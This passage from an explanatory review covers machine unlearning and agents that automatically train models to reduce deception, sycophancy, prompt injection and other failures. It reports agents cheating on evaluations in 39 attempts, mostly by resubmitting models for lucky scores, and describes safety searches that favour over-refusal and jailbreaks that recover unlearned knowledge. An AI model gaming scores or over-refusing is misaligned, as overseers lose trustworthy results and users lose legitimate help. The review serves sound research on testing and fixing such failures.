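where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer $y$. The function receives $z_f$ for the forget set and $z_r$ for the retain set from the model in training, and the same two quantities, $z_f^0$ and $z_r^0$, from the original model. It has no access to activations, so the search could never have come up with RMU. Every loss it can find is about outputs.

The search runs in four steps:

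1. **Propose.** Qwen writes ten losses and states for each how long to train. The software discards duplicates and code that doesn't run.
2. **Train.** For each loss, the software trains LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights, and then merges them into the model.
3. **Score.** A standard evaluation package tests the result. The score is half forgetting and half utility, meaning performance on what the model should keep. Losses that crash get zero.
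4. **Select and mutate.** Qwen sees the five best losses with their code, training curves and test results, and writes five variants of each. The three best of these 25 then get ten variants each.

EvoMU generates 65 loss functions per run, which takes 10 to 20 hours on two A100 GPUs. Qwen only writes code and reads results, and a fixed program does the rest, so EvoMU is an agent in a fairly weak sense.

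The selection matters because some of the first ten proposals are flawed. All ten reward high probability on the retain set and add a function of the forget set. One adds $0.2\,(z_f-z_f^0)^2$, which is smallest when the model answers the forget questions exactly as before, so it works against forgetting. Another contains $\log(1+z_f-z_f^0)$, which is undefined once $z_f$ has dropped by 1 or more. According to Batorski and Swoboda, no loss that worked against forgetting reached the final round.

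### A new loss with an old gradient

For TOFU-5%, the task of forgetting 5% of TOFU's invented authors, the search chose this loss, with seven passes over the data:

$$L = 1.2\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[z_f - z_f^0\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[z_r^0 - z_r\big]$$

- The first term falls as the answers to forget become less likely than they were in the original model.
- The second term falls as the answers to keep become more likely than they were.
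- The factor 1.2 gives forgetting slightly more weight.

Batorski and Swoboda describe the original model as a stable anchor in this loss. But $z_f^0$ and $z_r^0$ are fixed numbers that don't depend on the weights in training, so they drop out of the gradient:

$$\nabla L = 1.2\;\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[z_f] - \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[z_r]$$

This gradient is the same as that of gradient difference, an older method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The loss chosen for WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, has the same form, with a factor of 1.5, and was used for 300 training steps.

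Like the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has no lower bound. When training lowers the probability of each token in a forget answer from 5% to 0.25%, the first term falls by 3.6, although the answer was already very unlikely. That would outweigh a drop from 90% to 3% in the token probabilities of answers the model should keep. The loss works because training stops in time, and the search can also vary the stopping time.

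The loss for TOFU-10% is a real departure from gradient difference:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_f - 0.6\,\rho_r\big], \qquad \rho_f = e^{z_f-z_f^0}, \quad \rho_r = e^{z_r-z_r^0}$$

Here $\rho_f$ is the typical probability of a token in the forget answer as a share of its original value, and $\rho_r$ is the same for the retain answer. The gradient on a forget example has weight $\rho_f$, so when the token probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the weight is 0.01 and the example hardly affects training. NPO's weight fades in much the same way, so the search seems to have arrived at the same mechanism that keeps NPO stable. However, the retain gradient has weight $0.6\,\rho_r$, so it gets weaker as the model loses a retain answer, which is when the answer needs more protection.

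### Scores against human-designed losses

These results are for Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU-5%. Overlap measures how closely the model's wording matches the correct answer. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version.

| Model | Overlap, to forget | Probability, to forget | Overlap, to keep | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
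| Reference model | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| EvoMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

EvoMU's model retains far more knowledge about the authors it wasn't asked to forget than models trained with human-designed losses do. This would be useful to an engineer who had to delete only some authors.

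The forgetting results are less clearly a success. The reference model was never trained on the authors in question, yet its answers still overlap with the correct ones by 0.39, because answers about any author share a lot of wording. The answers from EvoMU's model have no overlap at all, so they don't look like those of a model that never learned the facts. NPO comes closer to the reference model on forgetting. The search could not have corrected this. On the two measures of forgetting that Batorski and Swoboda name in their score, the reference model would average 0.73 and EvoMU's model gets 0.995, so with utility about equal, the search would have rejected a perfect copy of the reference model.

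On WMDP, the aim is to bring accuracy on the biology questions down to chance, which is 25%, without losing accuracy on the general test MMLU. The target model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Model | Biology questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 26% |
| NPO | 27% | 51% |
| SimNPO | 25% | 44% |
| EvoMU | 25% | 53% |

EvoMU beats NPO by only two percentage points on each test. It beats gradient difference by a wide margin, although the gradients of the two methods differ only in their weighting. This wide margin must come from the weighting, the length of training, the adapters or some other setting.

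To check whether EvoMU does more than tune existing losses, Batorski and Swoboda tuned SimNPO with an extensive grid search on TOFU-10%. The tuned SimNPO still scored well below EvoMU. For TOFU-5% and WMDP, the loss to tune for this check is gradient difference. An ordinary program without a language model could vary that loss's weight and training time over 65 trials, and might well find the same settings as EvoMU.

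The search may also matter less than the number of attempts. When Qwen wrote up to 50 losses without any feedback, the best of them seemed to match the human-designed losses on TOFU-5%. The full search did better, but it tried more losses. It also keeps whichever of 65 models scored best on the benchmark, so EvoMU's published scores are partly due to luck.

MUSE tests whether a model has forgotten longer texts, either news articles or the Harry Potter books. On the news articles, EvoMU's model reproduced passages about as much as the reference model (18.6 against 20.8) and revealed much less about which articles it had been trained on than NPO's or SimNPO's. But it retained knowledge of the deleted articles' content, scoring 51.2 on questions about it, compared with 33.3 for the reference model.

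The loss for this task may explain part of that. It minimises $z_f - z_r$ but caps the difference at 1. Above the cap the gradient is zero, so a pair contributes nothing to training when its forget text is much more probable than its retain text. These pairs are likely to include the forget texts the model has memorised best.

### An unlearning competition

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with human experts on seven research competitions, including the machine unlearning competition at the NeurIPS 2023 conference. The unlearning competition targets an image model, so the results may not carry over to language models.

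The agents received a description of the problem, starter code with a simple baseline method, and development data. They could change only the folder that holds the method, and they couldn't see the test data or edit the scoring scripts. Each attempt allowed 50 steps and five hours, and the finished method had to run within half an hour on a GPU with 16 GB of memory. The software picked the version with the best development score and ran it on the hidden test. The final score is

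$$s' = 100\times\frac{s_{\text{agent}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{human}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

so the baseline gets 0 and the best human entry gets 100. These are the scores for unlearning, each from the best of eight attempts:

| Agent's model | Unlearning score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with ideas from o1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, with human ideas | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.2 |
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 5.6 |
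| o3-mini | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | −18.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | −94.7 |

Even the best agent closed only 12% of the gap to the top human entry. Claude's method scored almost as far below the baseline as the human winner scored above it. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues think it failed because it treated forgetting and retaining as separate objectives instead of optimising them together. The agent missed a known approach, since gradient difference already combines the two.

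GPT-4o did much better when it started from someone else's idea. But even with ideas from the top competitors and published papers, it reached only 6.8, so it apparently had trouble carrying out good ideas too. These models all came out between mid-2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### GPT-5.4 against a weak baseline

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave an easier unlearning task to six research agents, all using GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model older than Astra. The task, one of 18 in the machine learning benchmark, was to improve on plain gradient ascent for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU. Each agent had three runs, with 100 experiments per run.

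The task has a better target than EvoMU's search. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution, compares the probabilities that the unlearned model and the reference model give to the forget answers. A small $p$-value means that the test can easily tell the two models apart. For gradient ascent, $p$ is about $10^{-167}$, so Zou and colleagues use $-\log_{10}p$, which is 166.8 for the baseline and should come as close to zero as possible. An agent that reaches $m$ gets the score

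$$\frac{166.8-m}{166.8}$$

The six agents differ in how they search. The AI Scientist v1 develops a batch of ideas one after another, and what it learns from one idea doesn't influence the next. Its successor, v2, searches a tree of experiments and keeps a journal. AIDE and AIRA also search trees, Autoresearch keeps a change only if it helps, and OpenEvolve breeds a population of programs. The last column converts the score of each agent's best run back into $-\log_{10}p$:

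| Agent | Mean score | Best run | $-\log_{10}p$, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.944 | 0.962 | 6.3 |
| AIRA | 0.921 | 0.973 | 4.5 |
| Autoresearch | 0.896 | 0.973 | 4.5 |
| AIDE | 0.831 | 0.993 | 1.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.794 | 0.839 | 26.9 |

The scores look nearly perfect only because the baseline is so bad. At the usual 5% level, a model counts as indistinguishable from the reference model if $-\log_{10}p$ is below 1.3. Of the 18 runs, only AIDE's best met this threshold, with $p$ at about 0.07. A score of 0.97 corresponds to a $p$-value of about 1 in 100,000, so the test still easily distinguishes models with that score from the reference model.

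The comparison also leaves out stronger methods, such as NPO, that human researchers had developed by 2024 to improve on gradient ascent. An agent could have gained a lot here just by recalling NPO. Zou and colleagues found this task easier to improve on than any of the other 17. The AI Scientist v1 came first on unlearning although it tied for last on average across all the tasks, perhaps because one good idea was enough for this task and a more sophisticated search added little.

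### New data and retraining

An algorithm that an agent develops on one dataset may fail on another. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench to test this. The agent develops its algorithm on some datasets, and the software creates the code for the final test only after the agent has finished. The test uses the algorithm to train new models on datasets the agent was not told about. FML-bench also hides its test data, but its agent knows which benchmark it is working on.

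Unlearning is one of DiscoBench's 14 fields. It has three datasets and, judging by the formula Goldie and colleagues use to count tasks, 13 pretrained models. An agent might therefore develop a method on one model and dataset and have it tested on others.

Goldie and colleagues tested agents based on three open-weight models and rated them with Elo, a chess rating system in which a higher score means winning direct comparisons more often. In tasks where the agent writes one component, the best agent, based on DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 1,019 on the familiar datasets and 999 on the hidden ones. The standard human-designed components scored 1,111 and 1,133, so the agent's deficit grew from 92 points to 134 on new data. Only one of the 60 components is for unlearning, so these ratings are a much better measure of agents' algorithms in general than of their unlearning methods.

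A second experiment shows that scores on familiar datasets can be a poor guide to performance on hidden ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tuned the DeepSeek agent's instructions using between one and 30 practice tasks. The instructions tuned on five tasks scored slightly higher than those tuned on 30 on familiar datasets (1,063 against 1,047), but much lower on hidden datasets (978 against 1,067).

The most direct evidence on whether unlearning losses transfer comes from EvoMU. Batorski and Swoboda took the loss found on TOFU-5% and applied it unchanged to other unlearning tasks. On WMDP, it left biology accuracy at 33% and MMLU at 62%. The model forgot less than it did with the loss chosen for WMDP, but its general performance suffered less, as one would expect from two versions of gradient difference with different weights.

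The transferred loss also did well on TOFU-10%. Its utility was 0.58, the same as for the loss found on that task, and the model retained slightly more about the other authors. Its overlap on the forget questions was 0.23, which is closer to the reference model's 0.38 than the specialised loss's 0.04 was. The transferred loss failed on MUSE's news articles. The model's score for reproducing deleted passages was 42.2, about twice the reference model's, and an attacker could easily tell which articles it had been trained on. Batorski and Swoboda conclude that different unlearning problems need different losses, which the MUSE result supports but the results on the two TOFU tasks don't.

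Batorski and Swoboda also tested how easily a model unlearned with EvoMU's WMDP loss could relearn what was removed. They retrained it on 20% of the forget set for 1,000 steps, and did the same with models unlearned by NPO and SimNPO. The other two models soon recovered the biology knowledge, while the EvoMU model's score barely changed for about 800 steps, but all three ended up at similar levels. The unlearning scores in MLRC-Bench and FML-bench involve no retraining, so they don't measure how easily removed knowledge would return.

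The score that selected the loss did not include relearning, so the relearning test is independent, and EvoMU did clearly better on it. Batorski and Swoboda infer that their method forgets more thoroughly. It is at least as plausible that EvoMU did better because its loss keeps lowering an answer's probability after the answer has become unlikely, whereas NPO's loss weakens at that point. Retraining must then raise the probability further before accuracy changes, even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

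A future search could also score candidates on resistance to relearning. With this test, each WMDP candidate would need 1,300 training steps instead of 300, and the search would favour losses that withstand 1,000 steps of retraining, whether or not they remove any knowledge.

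## Can agents remove an unwanted behaviour by running the training themselves?

Agents that run the training themselves have made many unwanted behaviours much less frequent, but the experiments don't show that the tendencies behind them are gone. When Astra repaired Qwen, it had to find the weights responsible for the looping and work out new values for them. An agent that runs the training chooses the data, the loss and the length of training, and gradient descent adjusts the weights, so the agent doesn't need to know which weights produce the behaviour. It also has more freedom than the language model in EvoMU, which wrote the loss and set the training time but had no control over the data.

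That control matters because most unwanted behaviours have no ready-made forget set. An engineer who wants a model to forget a leaked letter can use the letter as the forget set, but a model doesn't learn to flatter its users from any single document. To remove flattery, the agent has to invent situations in which the model flatters, decide what a good answer would be, and add enough ordinary examples to keep the model useful.

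### A3: from one bad answer to a training set

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. It works in four stages:

1. **Explore.** The agent guesses what type of query provokes the behaviour. A tool called Bloom writes 20 harmful queries of that type, and the agent adds 20 harmless ones that look similar. It then varies the type slightly and tries again. Ten rounds produce roughly 1,100 queries of each kind.
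2. **Split.** It uses most of the queries for training and validation, and reserves some clearly different types for a final test.
3. **Train.** It fine-tunes LoRA adapters on a mixture of harmful, harmless and general-purpose queries. For the general-purpose ones, the target answers are the model's own from before the training.
4. **Adjust.** It reads the results, changes the mixture and settings such as the learning rate, and trains again, for 30 rounds in total.

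The goal was a failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most 1% on capability tests, with as few overly defensive answers to harmless queries as possible. A3 worked on three behaviours: sycophancy (here, giving in when a user wrongly rejects a correct answer), taking sides on political questions, and producing harmful content in response to "nesting jailbreaks", which combine several simple tricks.

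On sycophancy, A3 reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's failure rate on the reserved query types to 5.3%, and the model was overly defensive on only 1.1% of harmless queries. The result was weaker on an existing sycophancy benchmark, where the figure fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, and the agent itself had produced the queries for the first one. On an existing benchmark of political neutrality, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two general capability tests barely changed.

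A3 also did better than simpler procedures. One generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the 10% that provoked the worst answers, and trained on corrected versions of those answers. On nesting jailbreaks, its failure rates were 19% on the validation queries and 12.7% on the reserved types, well above the 5% goal. Another baseline mixed A3's data at random, but its settings were fixed in advance, whereas A3 had 30 rounds to tune them. An ordinary automatic search over the same settings would be a fairer comparison, but the A3 paper does not report one.

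The results depend on tuning. With the settings chosen for Qwen, the random mixture reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided such damage by devoting 85% of the training to general-purpose data, but it lowered Llama's sycophancy by only just over two percentage points.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that includes A3 among the training methods it can choose from. The system attacks a model with automated jailbreaks, trains it on the attacks that succeeded, and repeats the cycle with the improved model. It outperformed A3 on nearly all of the paper's safety tests. Against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack not used in the training, the average attack success rate across four models fell from 86.0% to 31.5%.

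### Ten behaviours and a research loop

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described a project that gave agents much more freedom. A3 used standard fine-tuning, but these agents could combine any training method with data they made themselves. The project, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent and small open models as targets.

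Before each run, four helper agents survey the published methods. Five research agents then work in parallel on one behaviour for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It reads the survey and the other agents' results, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper on the method before it has any results, so it can't adjust the explanation afterwards.
3. It submits its code to a monitor, another instance of Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor rejects code that uses benchmark data, or that trains on text from the agent or any larger model.
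4. It trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. It gets scores from a separate evaluator and shares them with the other agents.

The agents know which benchmarks count but never see the test questions. For each behaviour, the team also withheld one benchmark completely.

| Failure | What the model does | Target model | Larger model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen 4B (2×) | 96% |
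| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma 9B (4.5×) | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen 4B (2×) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | Olmo 7B (1.8×) | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | Olmo-3-7B | Phi 14B (2×) | 60% |
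| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | Phi 14B (3.7×) | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi 14B (4.7×) | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama 8B (2.7×) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | Phi 14B (2×) | 39% |
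| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen 4B (2×) | 26% |

The "larger model" column covers a later test, in which the team applied a leading method for each behaviour to a bigger model. The bigger models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many weights as the targets. Anthropic also cites a ratio of 4.5, which applies only to deception. The methods still helped on the bigger models, although six of the ten were at most about twice the target's size.

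### Safety headroom closed

The last column of the table gives the "safety headroom closed", the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method covers. For one benchmark $b$, it is

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

where the baseline is the score of the untrained target model and 1 is a perfect score. IWIBench calculates its gain in the same way. Each behaviour has three to five benchmarks, and the final figure is the geometric mean of their results.

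Suppose a method raises three benchmark scores from 0.50 to 0.90, from 0.60 to 0.92 and from 0.20 to 0.28. It closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the headroom. The ordinary average would be 0.57, but the geometric mean is

$$(0.8\times0.8\times0.1)^{1/3} = 0.4$$

If the last benchmark had stayed at 0.20, the result would be zero, so an agent gains little by improving on some benchmarks and neglecting another.

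How often the model still misbehaves depends on how often it did so before training, as well as on the share of headroom closed. If a model initially fails in 50% of test cases and a method closes 82% of the headroom, the model still fails in 9% of all test cases.

### Agents and human researchers on deception

In the best-known result, which concerns deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the headroom on average over several runs, and 82% in the run shown in the table. Six proposals from experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average.

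The six human proposals varied widely. The best two closed 68% and 51%, which is enough to account for the 20% average, so the other four apparently contributed almost nothing. The agents' 85% is 65 points above the human average but only 17 points above the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between agents and human researchers, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. Each had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which Chen's team then implemented. The agents tried about 160 methods against deception and took 9.7 hours to overtake the best human proposal. The best of so many noisy scores also tends to be partly due to luck. A fairer test would let the humans revise their ideas too, or compare their proposals with the agents' first attempts.

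The result is better evidence for the value of cheap, repeated experiments than for the quality of the agents' ideas. The agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from the literature. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* likewise reports that independent reruns converge on the same strategies and failure modes. The agents also did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not.

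### How the winning method for deception works

The best human idea and the winning agent method for removing deception both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. For example, Gemma-2-2B can correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, but may give a different answer when a user offers a tip for hearing something else.

The agent first recorded Gemma's answers to 280 ordinary questions. It then put the same questions into prompts that applied pressure and used the recorded answers as training targets, without any answers from a stronger model.

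Training only on such examples could teach Gemma to ignore or contradict whatever a user adds to a question. To prevent this, the agent included pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true, so Gemma can get both right only by responding to the statement's truth. In one prompt, Gemma must continue truthfully after a document that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The target answer briefly corrects this and then gives Gemma's own answer, Canberra. The other prompt is identical except that it names Canberra, and its target answer continues without a correction.

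Another group of examples contains harmless formatting instructions, which the model should obey. A program checks that each target answer follows its instruction. The agent made 2,000 to 2,600 examples in total and trained on them once with the ordinary next-token loss. It used rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices only, and left the MLPs frozen to protect the facts it assumed they held.

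Before the training, the agent wrote that Gemma already has the correct answers and that pressure changes only what it outputs. The method's success fits this explanation, since the training mostly repeats answers Gemma already gives in neutral conditions. The paper doesn't test the method with its parts removed, so it is unclear how much the paired statements added. The human proposal lacked those exact pairs and still closed 68% of the headroom, which suggests that most of the gain came from the core the two methods share.

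A separate experiment on sycophancy restricted the training methods and data that agents could use. Agents limited to plain supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the headroom with unaltered public data, and 4.5% when free to construct their own data. With that same freedom and the option of self-distillation, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%. Agents with no restrictions closed 26.4%. Their best method shifted the copy's activations away from a sycophantic direction and trained the model to match the altered copy. Each condition had only one run, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the choice of loss mattered more than the data.

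### What the capability check let through

A method counted only if it passed three tests: 300 MMLU questions on general knowledge, 200 GSM8K mathematics problems and 200 IFEval prompts on following instructions. The evaluator rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's. The tests had so few questions that a score could fall by about 11 to 13 percentage points before the evaluator rejected the method.

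The winning methods used some of this allowance. IFEval scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With the method for reward hacking, the most successful in the table, the GSM8K score also fell by 10 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance would rarely lower all ten IFEval scores, so the agents probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the paper, more cautiously describes capability as "largely" preserved.

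The paper lists the lack of measurements outside its three capability tests as one of its main limitations. A method could have harmed a model's ability to translate, program or hold long conversations without anyone noticing. This is a particular concern when an agent tries 150 methods and keeps the one with the best safety score, because the search does not penalise damage that the tests miss.

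A search for higher safety scores can favour a model that refuses harmless requests. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures together in GLM-4-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. The best method that passed all checks scored 21.6 on a combined safety measure. The search would have selected another method, which scored 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests.

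### Withheld benchmarks and simulated conversations

For each of the ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a withheld benchmark that tests the same kind of failure with different material. For deception, the agents tried to improve scores on three parts of the MASK benchmark, and the withheld test was DeceptionBench.

Results on a single withheld benchmark can still be misleading. In a side experiment on prompt injection, the agents had only one benchmark to improve, Open Prompt Injection, and closed 70.9% of its headroom. The winning method closed only 2.0% of the headroom on a second benchmark and made performance on a third worse (−11.9%). But it closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, the benchmark withheld in the main study, so it could have passed that study's test of generalisation despite failing on two of three unfamiliar benchmarks. Such a narrow fix is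 less likely in the main runs, where the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once.

Petri, an auditing tool, provides a more open-ended test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a scenario and talked to the target model for up to five turns. Acting as the judge, it also rated the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every behaviour and conversation length.

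The improvement varies a lot. In three-turn conversations, the winning method for prompt injection lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the safest possible rating. The winning method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although it closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did just as well in the audit, at 5.4. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two behaviours, so they leave open whether benchmark gains stop improving audit ratings beyond some point.

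Anthropic also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared the training data. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was directly trying to improve the Petri score, so the audit was not an independent test here. The released model's training also had to cover much more than these ten failures.

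A monitor found cheating in 39 of the main study's 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic project in which agents also cheated.

### A lower failure rate and a missing disposition

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a tendency to lie when lying is advantageous. A failure rate is an average over the conditions in a particular test, so training can lower it while leaving the disposition intact under other conditions.

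Suppose a model lies half the time when a user offers it a reward, and half the time when the truth would expose its own mistake. An agent trains and tests it only on offers of reward, and its rate of lying in those cases falls to 5%, which is 90% of the possible improvement. If the model still lies half the time in the other cases, it has learned only not to lie when offered a reward. The side experiment on prompt injection produced roughly this pattern, with a large gain on one benchmark and none on two others.

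A model that never fails in 200 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean up to 15,000 failures in a million similar conversations. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents can't work on failures so new or rare that no benchmark for them exists.

Removing a behaviour also differs from removing a fact. An engineer deleting Ines Falk's address wants the address itself out of the weights. A model that has stopped deceiving people still needs to know what is false, if only to write fiction or recognise a lie. Training should remove the tendency to deceive but leave the ability, so finding the ability in the weights wouldn't prove that the training had failed. It seems reasonable to treat a tendency as only a pattern of behaviour across situations, which enough varied tests would eventually show to be absent.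 Those tests would need to be much more varied than one withheld benchmark and a few short conversations.

Later training might also bring the old behaviour back. Developers often continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. If users reward flattering answers, this training pushes the model back towards sycophancy. A little of it may be enough if the agent's 30 minutes of training only outweighed the old tendency without removing it. Chen and colleagues state that they didn't test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They could test this by giving the treated and untreated models the same further training and comparing how often each misbehaves afterwards. A relearning test, which deliberately trains the old behaviour back in, would be more direct.

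## How is unlearning tested, and what have the tests found?

Researchers test unlearning in six main ways, each probing the model more deeply than the last. They ask the model direct questions, reword or translate the questions, check whether the texts it was meant to forget still score as familiar, read its internal activations, compress its weights, and retrain it briefly. Most scores for agents' unlearning methods so far come from direct questions.

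### Direct questions: TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

Asking a model a direct question shows whether it still gives the unwanted answer. This can reveal that unlearning has failed outright, but little else. The TOFU, WMDP and MUSE benchmarks all rely on such questions and differ mainly in what they count as success.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 invented authors. Like FML-bench, it compares the unlearned model with the reference model using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each question about a forgotten author, it calculates the probability a model gives to several wrong answers relative to a correct one. The test then measures the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of this ratio. For example, if 70% of the reference model's ratios lie below some value but only 45% of the unlearned model's do, the gap at that value is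 0.25. The score, called forget quality, is the test's $p$-value, which is the probability that two models that behave alike would show a gap at least this large by chance, and it can be at most 1.

A high $p$-value means little when there are few questions. Forgetting 1% of the authors involves only 40 questions, so the test rejects the unlearned model at the usual 5% level only if the gap reaches about 0.30. Forgetting 10% involves 400 questions, and a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The gap of 0.25 in the example would pass the smaller test and fail the larger one. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for its method when forgetting 1% of the authors, which is nearly perfect, but with so few questions it doesn't show that the two models are alike in any detail. Maini and his co-authors found that none of the methods they originally tried were effective.

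On WMDP's four-option questions, successful unlearning should lower a model's score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. A score far below 25% would be a warning sign, because a model that avoids the right answer more often than chance may still recognise it. Multiple choice also suits some unlearning methods better than others. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark study, recommends adding open-ended questions, because multiple choice can fail to show both excessive forgetting and the effect of training a model to refuse.

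For its longer texts, *MUSE* (2024) gives the model the start of a passage and compares the model's continuation with the original. It also asks the model questions about short excerpts, which GPT-4 was instructed to write so that nobody could answer them from common knowledge. Other tests measure what the model still knows about related texts it should remember, and whether an attacker could tell that it was trained on the forgotten texts. Two further criteria cover how unlearning handles large forget sets and repeated requests.

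### Rewording, translation and conversation

After unlearning, a model may withhold knowledge when asked one way but reveal it when the question is reworded. A model that refuses to give Ines Falk's address may still answer when a user asks in Spanish, or asks which bus stop is nearest to her home. The bus stop question takes two steps and requires the model to use the address without stating it. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) notes that TOFU includes paraphrased versions of its questions and answers to test for this.

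Such checks were rare before 2024. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, listed 17 earlier papers, none of which had tried other languages or jailbreaks. They then applied eight tests to one model, "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Harry Potter text in which generic content replaced the names and details of the books. GPT-4 judged how well the model continued passages about Harry Potter, and the resulting "familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original model's.

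The unlearning held up fairly well when Lynch and colleagues measured it with the familiarity score. The score stayed below the original model's in Spanish and Russian, although the original also did poorly in both languages. Two jailbreaks raised it modestly, as did the opening lines of the first book or a summary. But most of the difference between the models disappeared when the team asked trivia questions instead. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and nearly as well on questions with two options. The training had taught the model to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary in its stories, which lowers the familiarity score. It had also made the model less familiar with English mythology.

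*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 1,750% after unlearning with RMU or an older method, LLMU. An increase of 1,750% multiplies the score by 18.5, so the starting score was at most 5.4%. If the questions had four options, part of that increase only brought the model back to the 25% expected from random guessing.

One successful rewording is enough to show that the knowledge is still there, so an average over many prompts can hide a serious failure. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore uses the highest accuracy achieved by any jailbreak in a diverse set. It applies this measure to five methods, including the recent methods SimNPO, ELM and OrthoGrad. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) extends tests of gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to conversations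 with several turns.

A worst-case score needs a control. If 20 unrelated attacks each guess the answers to 100 four-option questions, the best will get about 33% right by luck. Evaluators should therefore run the same attacks on a model that never had the knowledge.

### Membership inference

Membership inference measures whether a model's probabilities reveal which texts were in its training data. It can expose traces of a text even if no question makes the model repeat it. MUSE uses a method that looks at the least probable tokens in a text, since these tend to be less improbable when the model has seen the text before. Let $A$ be the probability that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to the model, by this measure, than a random text it has never seen. MUSE's privacy score is then

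$$100\times\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{reference}}}$$

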